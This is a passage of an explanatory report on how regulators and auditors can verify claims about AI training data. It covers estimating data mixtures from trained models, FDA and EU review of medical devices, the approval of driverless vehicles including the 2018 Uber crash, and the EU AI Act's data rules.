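Here $\alpha_i$ is the unknown share of language $i$, and $c^{(t)}_{i,p}$ is the frequency of pair $p$ in a comparison text in that language after the earlier merges are applied. Thousands of these inequalities narrow the possible shares to a small range, and a standard optimisation method finds the best fit. The researchers estimated that 39% of the data used to train GPT-4o's tokenizer was in languages other than English, up from 3.2% for GPT-3.5's, and that 68 languages each made up at least 0.1% of the GPT-4o data.

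In tests with ten languages, the typical error in the estimated shares was about 0.015 percentage points. It rose to about 1.7 points when the comparison texts came from Wikipedia and the tokenizer's data came from the wider web, enough to hide a language with a share of 0.1%. The tokenizer's data may also differ from the model's. Meta reported that books made up 4.5% of the training data for its first LLaMA model, but the estimate from the tokenizer was 23.1%. Llama 3's tokenizer contains 100,000 merges copied from GPT-3.5's, which reflect OpenAI's data rather than Meta's.

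Text that a model generates without being given a topic should be closer to its training data. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) describes collecting 5,000 to 10,000 such texts from each of many models and using another language model to sort them by type. The estimated share of web text had a correlation of 0.916 with the true share. This shows that the method can rank models by this share, but not that its estimates are accurate, because a method that always gave half the true share would have a correlation of 1.

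Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *LLMSurgeon*, also correct for sorting errors. They measure how often their classifier confuses each type of text with each other type, arrange these rates in a matrix $C$, and look for the shares $\pi$ that best satisfy

$$\bar p \approx C^{\top}\pi,$$

where $\bar p$ contains the shares that the classifier reports. This extends the Rogan-Gladen correction to many categories. They score the result by its overlap with the documented mixture, which is 1 minus the total variation distance, and reached 94% for a version of OLMo with a billion parameters and 95% for LLaMA with 7 billion.

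Like the distance it is calculated from, overlap can look good even when the estimates for small groups are far off. In that OLMo model, the estimates for scientific papers and StackExchange posts were both below 0.1%, while the true shares were 2.3% and 2.9%. For the later OLMo 3, the method estimated books at 3.4% when the true share was 12.6%, and Wikipedia at 8.3% when it was 0.04%, yet the overlap was still 86.4%. By the same published figures, assuming that OLMo 3 used the earlier model's mixture would have given an overlap of 87.6%.

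The method also needs categories that look different from one another. With 87 programming languages, the overlap was 30%. Luo and colleagues warn that the training that turns a raw model into an assistant can distort the estimate, and they have not tested the method on multilingual data. The method is therefore little help in checking a claim about rare languages.

Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, estimate the shares from the model's parameters instead. They blend the parameters from before and after fine-tuning in different proportions to imitate the stages of training. At each stage they measure how strongly examples of each category would push the parameters towards the final model, and a small network converts these measurements into shares. The average error was 4.6 percentage points for the language model BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2, compared with 15.4 for always guessing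 equal shares. They leave large models to future work. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) suggests that methods of this kind could give outsiders a rough profile of a closed model's data. The errors so far are too large for a more precise one.

### What an audit of the skin-lesion classifier would need

Images that the developer never trained on can't influence the model, so the 50,000 padding images would not raise an estimate from property inference, as they would a count of the developer's files. But the parameters depend on how often each group's images were used in training, so a developer that repeated 20,000 images of dark skin until they made up 15% of the training batches might get the same result as one with 60,000 different images.

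If the auditor allows a margin of 10 percentage points on either side of 15%, a true share of 5% also passes. To catch that, the auditor would have to train its second classifier to separate shares below 15% from those above, and nobody has shown how well that works for photographs of skin. The closest comparison is the test on hand X-rays, but the lowest share tested there was 20%.

The auditor would also need suitable images. A shadow dataset as large as the developer's, with dark skin in 25% of its images, would need 100,000 such images, more than the developer claims to have. If the auditor used smaller datasets, the shadow models would differ from the developer's model for reasons unrelated to skin type.

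*Private Training Set Inspection in MLaaS* (Xu, 2023) describes a method with a similar requirement, meant for customers who pay for a model trained on custom data but never receive the data. The inspector samples people or other sources of data from the general population, uses shadow models to judge which contributed to the training set, and measures the diversity of those that did. Xu reports good results in a language application but acknowledges that inspectors may be unable to draw such a sample; an auditor, for example, can't freely sample the patients of ten hospitals.

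Computing power is less of an obstacle for a model of this size. Duddu and colleagues trained 1,000 shadow models in 50 to 173 minutes on one graphics processor. If the skin-lesion classifier took a day to train on one processor, training 1,000 copies would take ten days on 100 processors. A regulator could pay for that, and a few hundred copies might be enough. The developer would have to hand over the model's parameters, and the auditor would have to confirm that hospitals use the same parameters.

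For the largest language models, an auditor could not afford to repeat the training even once, has no comparable collection of text, and usually can't get the parameters. Training small shadow models doesn't solve the problem, because a classifier built to read the parameters of a small model can't simply be applied to a much larger one. Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data*, also consider methods that need shadow models impractical for modern large models. Their alternative, tested on image generators, estimates how much of a given dataset a developer used. That could help a hospital find out how many of its own photographs went into a model, but it does not give a group's share of all the data.

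## How do medical device regulators check claims about data?

Medical device regulators can keep a product off the market, so they can demand information that other outsiders have to infer from the finished model. In the United States, a manufacturer normally seeks FDA authorization in one of two ways. In a 510(k) submission, it argues that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. In a De Novo request, which DermaSensor used, the manufacturer asks the agency to classify a new kind of device. In both cases, the evidence about the data comes mainly from documents the manufacturer wrote.

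### What the FDA asks

The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025) has the most detailed list of what those documents should contain. For fiscal 2026, the FDA put the final version on the lower of its two priority lists. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency made it a top priority for the next twelve months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Even final guidance isn't binding. A manufacturer can take another approach if it satisfies the law, and "should" means only that the agency recommends something.

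In the draft, the FDA asks for the same details about training data and test data, and for a justification wherever the two differ. The manufacturer should name every clinical site, give the dates of collection and the size of each dataset, and explain any use of synthetic data. It should state its criteria for removing records, who labelled the rest, and how the labellers settled disagreements. To show that the data represent the intended patients, it should report the sampled patients' age, sex, race, ethnicity, height and weight, the type and severity of their disease, and the equipment and settings that produced the images. It should report how well the device performs for each of these groups.

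The developer of the skin-lesion classifier could not answer all this with a single figure of 15%. A breakdown by disease would show whether any of the dark-skin images were of melanomas, and the account of data cleaning would cover the 20,000 images the developer removed as blurred or badly lit. But the FDA's examples of patient characteristics include race and ethnicity, not skin type. A manufacturer that lacks data on a characteristic may explain why and justify using the dataset anyway, so a gap like the 367 DermaSensor training entries with no recorded skin type would not necessarily block a submission.

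The draft sets no minimum share or count for any group. The closest it comes is suggesting that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate for testing a device on patients.

Manufacturers that start from an existing model should also name the dataset used to train it, but a company that builds a device on someone else's language model may not know what that dataset was. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices and asked for comments on how to evaluate these devices before they are sold.

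The draft builds on ten principles of good machine learning practice that the FDA, Health Canada and Britain's medicines and devices regulator published in 2021. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum issued its own version in January 2025. Under these principles, training and test data should each represent the intended patients, be large enough, and be independent of the other. Each principle is about a paragraph long and none contains a number, so a regulator can use them to raise questions with a manufacturer but would have difficulty using them to fail one.

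### What European notified bodies check

In the European Union, all but the lowest-risk devices need a certificate from a notified body, usually a private company that a national authority has designated. The governing law, the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, manage its risks, and provide clinical evidence for the patients it is meant for. The regulation has no specific requirements for training data.

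The notified body audits the manufacturer's quality system and reads the technical documentation for its devices, including the clinical evaluation. For the medium-risk classes, IIa and IIb, it reads the files for a sample of the manufacturer's devices. It can ask for further evidence or tests. After certification, it audits the manufacturer every year and makes at least one unannounced visit every five years.

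In 2024 Team-NB, an association of notified bodies (the organisations that assess medical devices for the EU market), published a questionnaire on AI devices. It includes questions about how the manufacturer collected and labelled its data, how it divided the data into training and test sets, and why the data suit the intended patients. A manufacturer with good documentation can answer all of these. The Medical Device Regulation does not require the notified body to open the dataset and count the images, although the EU's AI Act has its own rules on access to data.

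Outsiders also learn less in Europe. The EU requires a public summary of the clinical evidence only for implants and for devices in the highest-risk class. *Challenges and Recommendations in Regulating AI Medical Devices in the European Union*, a literature review, reports proposals to amend the Regulation so that manufacturers must tell users what types of data they used for training and validation.

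### Inspections, source records and sealed test sets

A reviewer who has only documents can look for contradictions, but a careful forger won't leave any. The FDA can also send inspectors through its Bioresearch Monitoring programme, which covers studies of both drugs and devices. An inspector visits a hospital or clinic that took part in a study and compares some of the study's entries with the source records (the patient's chart, the laboratory report, the signed consent form or the original scan).

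For the skin-lesion classifier, an inspector could pick 50 entries at one of the ten hospitals and check that each patient exists, that someone took the photograph on the stated date, and that the skin type and biopsy result match the chart. This would give evidence that the records are real and correctly labelled, which no cryptographic method can do. The check is possible only if the hospital has kept a key that links each anonymised image to a patient.

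In 2002, FDA inspectors used this method on a safety study of the antibiotic Ketek, which had enrolled more than 24,000 patients. David Ross, a former FDA reviewer, describes the result in *The FDA and the Case of Ketek* (2007). The inspectors visited the doctor who had enrolled the most patients, over 400, and found that she had invented some of them. She was sentenced to 57 months in prison. Inspections of nine other busy sites also turned up serious violations, and the FDA decided it could not rely on the study to support approval of the drug.

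The inspectors had chosen sites with high enrolment rather than a random sample. This is a good way to find fraud, but inspectors can't use it to estimate how much of the remaining data is false. An inspector of the skin-lesion data might likewise start with a hospital that supplied surprisingly many images of dark skin.

These inspections normally cover the clinical study that supports an application. For an AI device, that study usually produces the test data, while the training images may come from old hospital archives or a data broker. An inspector can therefore verify every test record without learning anything about the training images.

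The FDA can also compare submissions with one another. In February 2024, it warned device manufacturers that some outside laboratories were fabricating test results or copying them from other companies' submissions. Only someone with access to many companies' files can notice such copying. A regulator that kept codes for the images in every submission could similarly check whether two developers had passed off the same photographs as images of patients from different hospitals.

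A sealed test set guards against a different kind of cheating, in which a developer trains on the test records or keeps adjusting the model until it does well on them. In its draft guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe how they kept the test data away from the people who built the model, and says the test data should generally come from different sites than the training data. It also asks about any difference between the version tested and the version released.

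The manufacturer usually holds the sealed set itself, so regulators have to trust that it kept the set sealed. It is safer for an independent custodian to hold the set. The Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center, a publicly funded US collection of medical images, withholds about a fifth of its images from researchers for use in independent tests. A developer whose model is tested on these images receives the score but not the images.

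Regulators and courts can penalise false statements. Every 510(k) submission includes a signed statement that the contents are truthful and omit no material fact, and anyone who knowingly lies to a US federal agency risks up to five years in prison. Under a policy from 1991, the FDA can also stop reviewing a company's applications until the company has shown that its data are reliable. In Europe, each member state sets its own penalties, and a notified body can suspend or withdraw a certificate. But prosecutors have to prove that the person knew the statement was false, which rules out a case against a developer that trusted bad labelling software and reported 15% in good faith.

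### How many devices disclose their data

Outsiders can't see the submissions, but the FDA publishes a summary for each device. Lui and Wang (2026) note in *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries* that such summaries are among the few regulatory texts that hospitals, patients and researchers can routinely read. Several teams have counted what the summaries contain.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) covered 691 devices that the FDA had cleared by July 2023. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) covered the 168 devices authorised in 2024. *Artificial Intelligence in Diagnosis and Management of Alzheimer's Disease and Related Dementias* (Chen, Ross and colleagues, 2025) covered 24 devices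 for dementia.

| Study | Information in the FDA summary | Share of devices |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Demographic make-up of participants | 4.5% |
| Lin and colleagues | Performance by group | 8.7% |
| Lin and colleagues | Number of study sites | 18.4% |
| Almarie and colleagues | Sex | 43.5% |
| Almarie and colleagues | Race or ethnicity | 15.5% |
| Chen and colleagues | Training data | 41.7% |
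| Chen and colleagues | Validation data | 8.3% |

Disclosure has improved, but by less than the jump from 4.5% to 43.5% suggests. All 31 devices behind the first figure reported the proportion of participants from ethnic minorities, so it is better compared with the share of devices that reported race or ethnicity in 2024. Almarie and colleagues put that share at 15.5%, and cite an earlier review that found this information for 3.6% of devices up to 2023. Lin and colleagues also found that summaries gave results by group for 2.5% of devices before 2021 and 19.3% afterwards.

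Only one of the 691 devices came with results by skin tone, so a hospital would have had almost no data for comparing the hypothetical classifier with its competitors on dark skin.

Journal articles fill some of the gaps. Among 24 dementia devices, Chen and colleagues found validation data for ten in journals and for two in FDA summaries. Neither source had any information on training or validation data for half of the devices, according to AuntMinnie's *Data transparency is lacking for FDA-cleared Alzheimer's AI technology*.

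None of these counts measures what the FDA received. A manufacturer may have reported every patient's age and ethnicity in a confidential submission and left them out of the summary. The agency could fix that without new technology by publishing the demographic tables it already has.

### Testing the device instead

A regulator can avoid most of the difficulties in checking training data by testing the finished device on each group instead. A group's low share of the training data harms patients only if it makes the device worse, for example by causing it to miss melanomas on dark skin. Testing the device on dark skin measures its performance there directly. The developer doesn't have to provide logs, proofs or counts, and can keep its dataset secret.

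This argument is stronger when a group's share of the training data is a weaker predictor of how well the device works for that group. Several teams have measured this relationship by training the same kind of model on data with different proportions of each group.

The best-known experiment appears in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (2020), by Agostina Larrazabal and colleagues. They trained models to recognise diseases on chest X-rays from two large collections, keeping the number of images fixed and setting the share of women at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Models did worse on whichever sex had fewer training images. Even when that sex made up a quarter of the images, average performance on it was significantly lower than with a balanced set.

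Observational studies often also find that models do worse on groups that are poorly represented in the data. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that models did worse on age groups with few images and worse on women than on men. But the gap between the sexes was smaller but still present in two collections with a more even balance of men and women. Because the study didn't vary each group's share of the images, the age result could also mean that X-rays of the oldest patients are harder to read.

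Later experiments show that the 2020 finding does not always hold. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies in which performance on women's medical images stayed flat or fell as the share of women in the training data rose. The researchers' own experiments covered chest X-rays, the skin-lesion collection HAM10000 and online comments. The team first trained a model on a random part of each dataset, then trained it further on eleven mixtures in which one group's share of the records ranged from 0% to 100%.

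The effect depended heavily on the group. On chest X-rays, accuracy for older patients was the same whether the further training included only older patients or none. On HAM10000, which combines images from several sources, the model was almost 10% less accurate on one source if the further training left it out. In fits across the whole range, raising a group's share of the data from 0% to 100% improved accuracy by between 0 and 14 percentage points, depending on the group. Groups that were rare at the start, or on which the model did badly, did not consistently gain more from extra data.

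Alloula and colleagues propose that what matters is how differently the model represents the groups. A neural network converts each image into a list of numbers, $Z$, and its last layer bases the diagnosis on that list. Suppose that for patients with the same true diagnosis $y$, the distributions of $Z$ in groups 0 and 1 are within a total variation distance of $\varepsilon$. Then for any last layer,

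$$\big|\Pr(\text{correct}\mid y,\ \text{group }1)-\Pr(\text{correct}\mid y,\ \text{group }0)\big|\le\varepsilon.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is small, retraining the last layer on a different mixture can't create a large gap between the groups. If the model separates the groups, what it learns from one may not carry over to the other, and each group's share can have a large effect. The formula assumes the rest of the network stays fixed, but in the experiments the effect of a group's share also tended to grow with the distance between the groups.

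The result is less reassuring because the starting model had trained on a random part of the same dataset, so it had already seen groups that made up 0% of the further training. The experiments therefore don't show that a developer can leave a group out altogether. Larrazabal's team, by contrast, trained models on X-rays from one sex only.

A regulator cannot predict how many melanomas the classifier will miss from knowing that 15% of its training data shows dark skin, because the same share might be enough for one model and too little for another. If a good test on dark skin is available, its result should count for more than the share.

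### Why a test on each group is not enough

A good test on a small group is hard to arrange. Lin and colleagues found a median sample size of 300 among the device summaries that gave one. If 15% of 300 patients had dark skin, perhaps five of those 45 people would have a melanoma. A classifier that misses 45% of such melanomas would still have a 5% chance of catching all five ($0.55^5$), so catching all five would not rule out a miss rate that high.

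A regulator would need around 138 melanomas on dark skin to estimate a detection rate of about 90% to within five percentage points. At the rate mentioned earlier for darker-skinned populations, 0.9 cases per 100,000 people a year, it would take about 15 million people to produce that many cases in a year. When the FDA faced this problem with DermaSensor, it authorised the device but required the company to run further tests after launch, including on groups with few melanomas in the earlier studies.

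For such groups, the number of training images is weaker evidence than a test result, but it may be the only evidence available before the device goes on sale. It also helps the regulator decide what to test first. If the developer's records show 60,000 images of dark skin but only 12 melanomas among them, the regulator should start with melanoma on dark skin.

Tests by group also cover only the groups that someone thought to record. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) describes a model for detecting enlarged hearts on chest X-rays. Its results for men and women differed by no more than 0.02 on any of four measures. The researchers then used software to sort the images by visual similarity, so they could check for poor performance in groups that no hospital had labelled.

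They also point out that groups with different rates of disease are hard to compare. A model might detect 50% of sick patients and correctly clear 95% of healthy ones in every group. It would then classify 90.5% of people correctly in a group where 10% are sick, but only 81.5% in a group where 30% are. A regulator should therefore ask for both rates in each group, which divides an already small sample again.

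Wrong labels can harm a model's performance on a group more than a shortage of data from that group. Forkert and Glocker (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, deliberately mislabelled mammograms from one group of scanners and trained a model to recognise dense breast tissue. The model detected 89.8% of the positive cases in that group when they chose its cut-off using a validation set with correct labels, but only 51.8% when the validation set contained the same errors. The mislabelled group was the larger one, so having more data did not prevent the drop.

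Quirks shared by the training and test data can hide errors too. The FDA gives the example of melanoma photographs that include a ruler. A model trained on them may learn to recognise rulers, and it will pass the test if the test photographs come from clinics that also include rulers. The regulator can spot this only by comparing how the developer collected the training and test data.

Hardly any AI devices have gone through a prospective trial, which follows patients forward from the start of the study and would settle the question. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports that researchers could link only 34 of 1,357 devices to a registered prospective trial. Many of the studies they examined had small, homogeneous groups of patients and reported few results for subgroups.

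A test is valid only if the model did not train on the test records, and someone still has to check the training data to confirm that. Comparing the images' codes would miss a second photograph of the same mole, so the hospitals would do better to compare patient lists.

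## How do vehicle regulators check claims about driving conditions?

A company that trains a driverless car makes coverage claims about rain, darkness, roundabouts and cyclists rather than about groups of people. Coverage here means that its recordings cover a range of conditions, with a minimum number for each rather than a fixed share. The company needs enough recordings of fog, for example, and enough of each thing that can happen in fog.

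The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which contains the EU's rules for approving driverless vehicles, defines a system's operational design domain (ODD) as the conditions under which it is "specifically designed to function". These include limits on weather, place, time of day, and the kinds of road and traffic. The manufacturer sets these limits. The vehicle must recognise them and bring itself to a safe stop when it reaches one, for instance when snow begins to fall.

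The operational design domain (ODD) serves as the reference population, and the developer chooses it. A company without recordings of snow can exclude snow from its ODD. This makes its claim to cover the whole ODD easier to meet without adding recordings. The exclusion is reasonable if the car does stop when it snows, which an authority can test.

### Why the combinations multiply

A car has to handle combinations of conditions, and their number grows quickly. The values in this table are invented, except for the ten events, which the European Commission lists as examples for other vehicles.

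| Dimension | Values | Number | Combinations so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | dry, light rain, heavy rain, snow, fog | 5 | 5 |
| Light | day, dusk, night with street lights, night without | 4 | 20 |
| Road | motorway, rural road, city street, junction, roundabout, car park | 6 | 120 |
| Event | vehicle ahead brakes, another vehicle cuts in, and eight more | 10 | 1,200 |

The same list has another 16 events involving pedestrians, cyclists, animals, debris and other objects. Including them would bring the total to 3,120 cells, and dividing each cell into five speed bands would make 15,600.

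Ordinary driving covers combinations of conditions very unevenly. Suppose that 1% of a company's clips show fog, 5% an unlit road at night, 5% a roundabout and 1% a vehicle cutting in. If these conditions were independent, a million clips would include, on average, 0.25 clips with all four, and ten million would include two or three.

Engineers therefore have to choose which cells to fill. They first remove those that can't occur or lie outside the ODD. Excluding snow and fog, for example, leaves 720 of the 1,200. They can then rank the rest by how often the situation arises and how much harm it could cause.

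Another method, borrowed from software testing, requires every pair of values to occur together at least once. The table contains 224 such pairs, and 60 well-chosen cells can cover them all. Those 60 would include fog at night and a vehicle cutting in during fog, but perhaps not a vehicle cutting in during fog at night. A developer who filled only those cells could truthfully claim "full pairwise coverage" with 95% of the table empty. Covering every combination of three values takes at least 300 cells.

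Recorded driving data is a poor guide to the situations it leaves out. The European Commission says scenarios can be found by sorting through data or by having experts search systematically for hazards. It adds that, for critical scenarios, engineers should not limit themselves to values already in databases. They can stage rare cases on a test track or simulate them.

### What the ISO standards ask about training data

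ISO 21448, published by the International Organization for Standardization in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing in the vehicle has broken. For example, a camera system may work as designed and still miss a pedestrian against a low sun. The standard divides scenarios into known and unknown, and into hazardous and harmless. Engineers have to reduce the risk from known hazards and search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Gaps in the training data are one possible cause of these hazards, and an annex gives guidance on machine learning.

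ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, addresses AI in road vehicles and covers data in more detail. The developer bases the requirements for each dataset on what the system has to do safely. It then analyses how the dataset could fall short, checks the finished dataset against the requirements, and maintains it as conditions change. The properties to consider include completeness, representativeness, accurate labels, traceable origins and the independence of training data from test data. The document sets no minimum number of clips for fog or any other condition.

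ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 are both voluntary. The manufacturer's own safety staff or a testing company it pays usually checks compliance. The EU's 2022 rules require official assessors to be competent in an earlier version of ISO 21448, but don't require manufacturers to follow it. The rules predate ISO/PAS 8800.

### How approval works in the EU

A regulator can't establish that a driverless car is safe just by letting it drive. The European Commission suggests a rough target of at most one death per ten million hours of operation. If no one dies in *n* hours, the upper limit on the death rate, with 95% confidence, is about 3/*n* per hour. A company would therefore need about 30 million hours without a death to show that its cars meet the target. A thousand cars driving day and night would take nearly three and a half years to do this.

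Regulators therefore combine several kinds of evidence, in what the UN calls a multi-pillar approach. The EU version has five parts.

The first is an audit of the safety management system, meaning the manufacturer's procedures for designing, testing and updating the vehicle and for following up failures. The certificate lasts at most three years, and the authority can withdraw it. An auditor could check whether the company has a procedure for detecting gaps in its data, but even a good procedure doesn't prove that the data are good.

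Next, the manufacturer presents its argument that the vehicle is safe, which the UN calls a safety case and the EU calls a safety concept. The manufacturer identifies the hazards and explains what it has done about each. The authority spot-checks whether the reasoning is logical, the vehicle matches it, and the tests cover a reasonable range of scenarios. The manufacturer can keep the most sensitive analyses on its premises, but the authority may inspect them there, much as lawyers inspect training data in a secure room.

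Simulation can fill thousands of cells with little effort, but if the simulated fog is too easy to see through, the results of all the foggy tests will be misleading. The manufacturer therefore has to compare its simulator with reality, estimate the remaining error and record which version produced each result. It must also show that the data used to check the simulator cover the functions the simulator imitates. This is the closest the rules come to a check on data coverage, but it applies to the data used to check the simulator, not the data used to train the car.

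The authority must also carry out or witness physical tests, because approval cannot rest on simulation alone. The minimum list of tests includes a dummy pedestrian crossing at 5 km/h, a dummy cyclist at 15 km/h, and objects such as a fallen scooter. The authority chooses the combinations of speed, position and road curvature, and can add scenarios from anywhere in the ODD. The manufacturer must satisfy the authority that the vehicle would also be safe in untested conditions, so most of the 1,200 cells would depend on the manufacturer's own evidence.

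Physics helps with some of them. When a vehicle or cyclist cuts in, the rules require the car to avoid a collision if the time left before impact exceeds

$$\frac{v}{2\beta} + \rho + \frac{\tau}{2}.$$

Here $v$ is the difference in speed, $\beta$ is the strongest braking (6 m/s² for most vehicles), $\rho$ is the 0.1 seconds before braking begins, and $\tau$ is the 0.3 seconds the brakes take to reach full force. At a difference of 60 km/h, the limit is 1.64 seconds. Because the formula sets the pass mark at every speed, a few tests can support conclusions about the speeds in between. But the formula assumes that the car has detected the cyclist. Training data matter most for this detection, and a test on a clear day reveals little about whether it would succeed in fog.

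The fifth part starts after approval. The manufacturer must report serious crashes without delay, and must report within a month if the system operated outside its ODD. Once a year it has to show that the vehicles perform on the road as they did in the assessment. The authority can request the data behind these reports.

Until recently, the EU let manufacturers register no more than 1,500 vehicles of each driverless type a year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) describes lifting that limit first for automated valet parking, where cars park themselves at up to 30 km/h. One of the added tests uses the smallest road user the system can detect, but the manufacturer specifies what that is. An authority worried about toddlers should use its power to demand extra tests.

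### The UN regulation and American self-certification

The UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted the first global regulation on fully automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). *ADS* (2026), a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists much the same elements as those in the EU's rules: a safety management system; virtual, track and road tests; a safety case; and monitoring after launch. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Sidley, notes that the draft regulation relies on the safety case instead of a single measure of performance.

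A parallel text, UN Regulation No. 185, is meant for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals. It was still a draft in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) sent it to governments on 30 July, and it will take effect six months later unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object.

The global regulation doesn't bind manufacturers until a country writes it into its own law. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China is drafting mandatory standards that add more detailed requirements. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) would have to go through its own process first. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that a country may adopt all or part of the text, or notify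 the forum that it cannot.

In the United States, no federal authority approves a car before it goes on sale. The manufacturer certifies that the car meets federal safety standards, which cover areas such as brakes, lights and crash protection, and NHTSA can later investigate defects and order recalls. Some states add requirements. California, for example, requires a permit for driverless cars, and applicants must state the ODD, the conditions in which the car is designed to drive itself.

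NHTSA also collects crash reports on automated vehicles, and in 2026 it sought to continue this for another three years with simpler requirements. In October, NHTSA (2026) presented possible chapters for new guidance, including safety cases, safety management and validation methods. Under this system, the public learns that a driving condition is poorly covered mainly from failures on the road.

### Does any authority look at the training data?

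Neither the EU nor the United States requires an authority to examine a driverless car's training data before the car goes on the road, and no authority is known to do so routinely. The EU's 2022 rules contain no requirement about training data. Their closest provision requires a manufacturer whose system keeps learning in use to document how it processes the data. An assessor could ask to see an analysis of the dataset, but the manufacturer may not have made one.

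The draft UN rules contained a statement on the use of AI, and two industry associations, CLEPA and OICA, proposed a clarification to it in *ADS* (2025). The rules may change further. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the working group has asked to prepare at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029.

Vehicle regulators have in effect chosen to judge the product and the company through audits, scenario lists, tests and crash reports, instead of counting the clips in the training data. This approach is weakest for conditions that neither the manufacturer nor the authority thought of.

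### A pedestrian outside the crosswalk

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major US transport accidents, published its findings in November 2019.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier movements, so it failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path. The investigators found that the system's design did not account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. When the software detected the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had designed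 this delay to avoid false alarms.

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the collision was the safety operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also blamed Uber for inadequately assessing safety risks and poorly supervising its operators, and Arizona for insufficient oversight. Uber had switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the collision for the investigators, and the built-in braking avoided it in 17.

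Counting training clips might not have revealed this gap. Uber could have had thousands of clips of people crossing away from crosswalks, and the software would still have had no way to predict where such a person was going. A list of scenarios would have been more likely to expose the gap. The European Commission now includes a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk among its example events. But its minimum tests, though written after the crash, can still miss the exact combination that caused it, because they use a pedestrian or a cyclist rather than a person pushing a bicycle, and they let the authority decide whether to test in the dark.

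### What carries over to other AI systems

A declared domain of use would suit many other AI products. The skin-lesion developer could state the ages, skin types, body sites and cameras its classifier is meant for, and the software could refuse images from other cameras. An auditor would then have specific limits to check. Excluding people does more harm, though. Unlike a passenger who can wait for snow to stop, a patient excluded for their skin type can't wait for it to change, so a regulator should accept an excluded camera more readily than an excluded group. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot can list the languages it supports but can hardly list everything people will ask.

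Having the authority choose the tests would also work well for image classifiers. After the developer submits the classifier, a regulator with its own collection of images could decide to test it on cheap-phone photos of melanomas on the soles of dark-skinned patients. Running a thousand images takes minutes, compared with months to stage a thousand encounters on a track.

The physical tests are harder to copy. An authority can buy a standard dummy pedestrian and send it across the road at exactly 5 km/h, but there is no standard artificial melanoma for testing a skin cancer classifier. The braking formula connects results at one speed with results at the next, but no formula connects results on one skin type with results on another. A regulator could use artificially darkened photographs, but it should then require proof, as it would for a driving simulator, that the classifier performs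 the same on the artificial images as on real ones.

Requiring developers to report errors after approval would help with groups too small to test beforehand, but only if someone notices the errors. A crash is obvious immediately, but a missed melanoma may be discovered a year later at another hospital, where nobody knows that a classifier was involved. The developer would need clinics to agree to send it later diagnoses, recorded by skin type, for its annual report to be informative.

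## What can AI regulators and auditors demand today?

The European Union's AI Act goes further than the rules for medical devices and driverless cars. It requires representative training data for high-risk AI systems and gives officials and outside assessors access to the datasets. But the EU has postponed these rules, and they will not apply to the skin-lesion classifier before August 2028. Until then, outsiders mostly depend on published summaries, contracts with developers and consumer-protection law.

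### What the AI Act requires

High-risk systems include AI in certain products that already need outside approval, such as much medical software. They also include AI for eight sensitive areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services (such as credit), policing, migration, and courts and elections.

Article 10 sets the data rules. Its current wording, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 10*, requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors, in view of the system's intended purpose. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the groups of people the system is for, and reflect the place and setting of use. The developer has to look for biases and gaps in the data and work out how to deal with them.

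Article 10 sets no minimum share or count, so 15% dark skin neither passes nor fails by itself. An assessor has to compare it with the people the classifier is for, and the developer decides who they are. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up edition of the Act, gives the Act's definition of intended purpose as the use that the developer specifies in its instructions, technical documents and "promotional or sales materials". A narrower purpose makes the data easier to defend, but a developer that advertises its classifier for every skin type can't excuse a shortage of dark skin by pointing to a manual that mentions only pale skin.

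Article 10 also allows several datasets to meet the requirements together. That makes sense for images from ten hospitals, but the wording leaves open whether a developer may pool its training data with its validation data. Dark skin is recorded for about 1% of DermaSensor's training entries and 16% of its tuning entries. If the two sets were pooled, the figure would be 5%.

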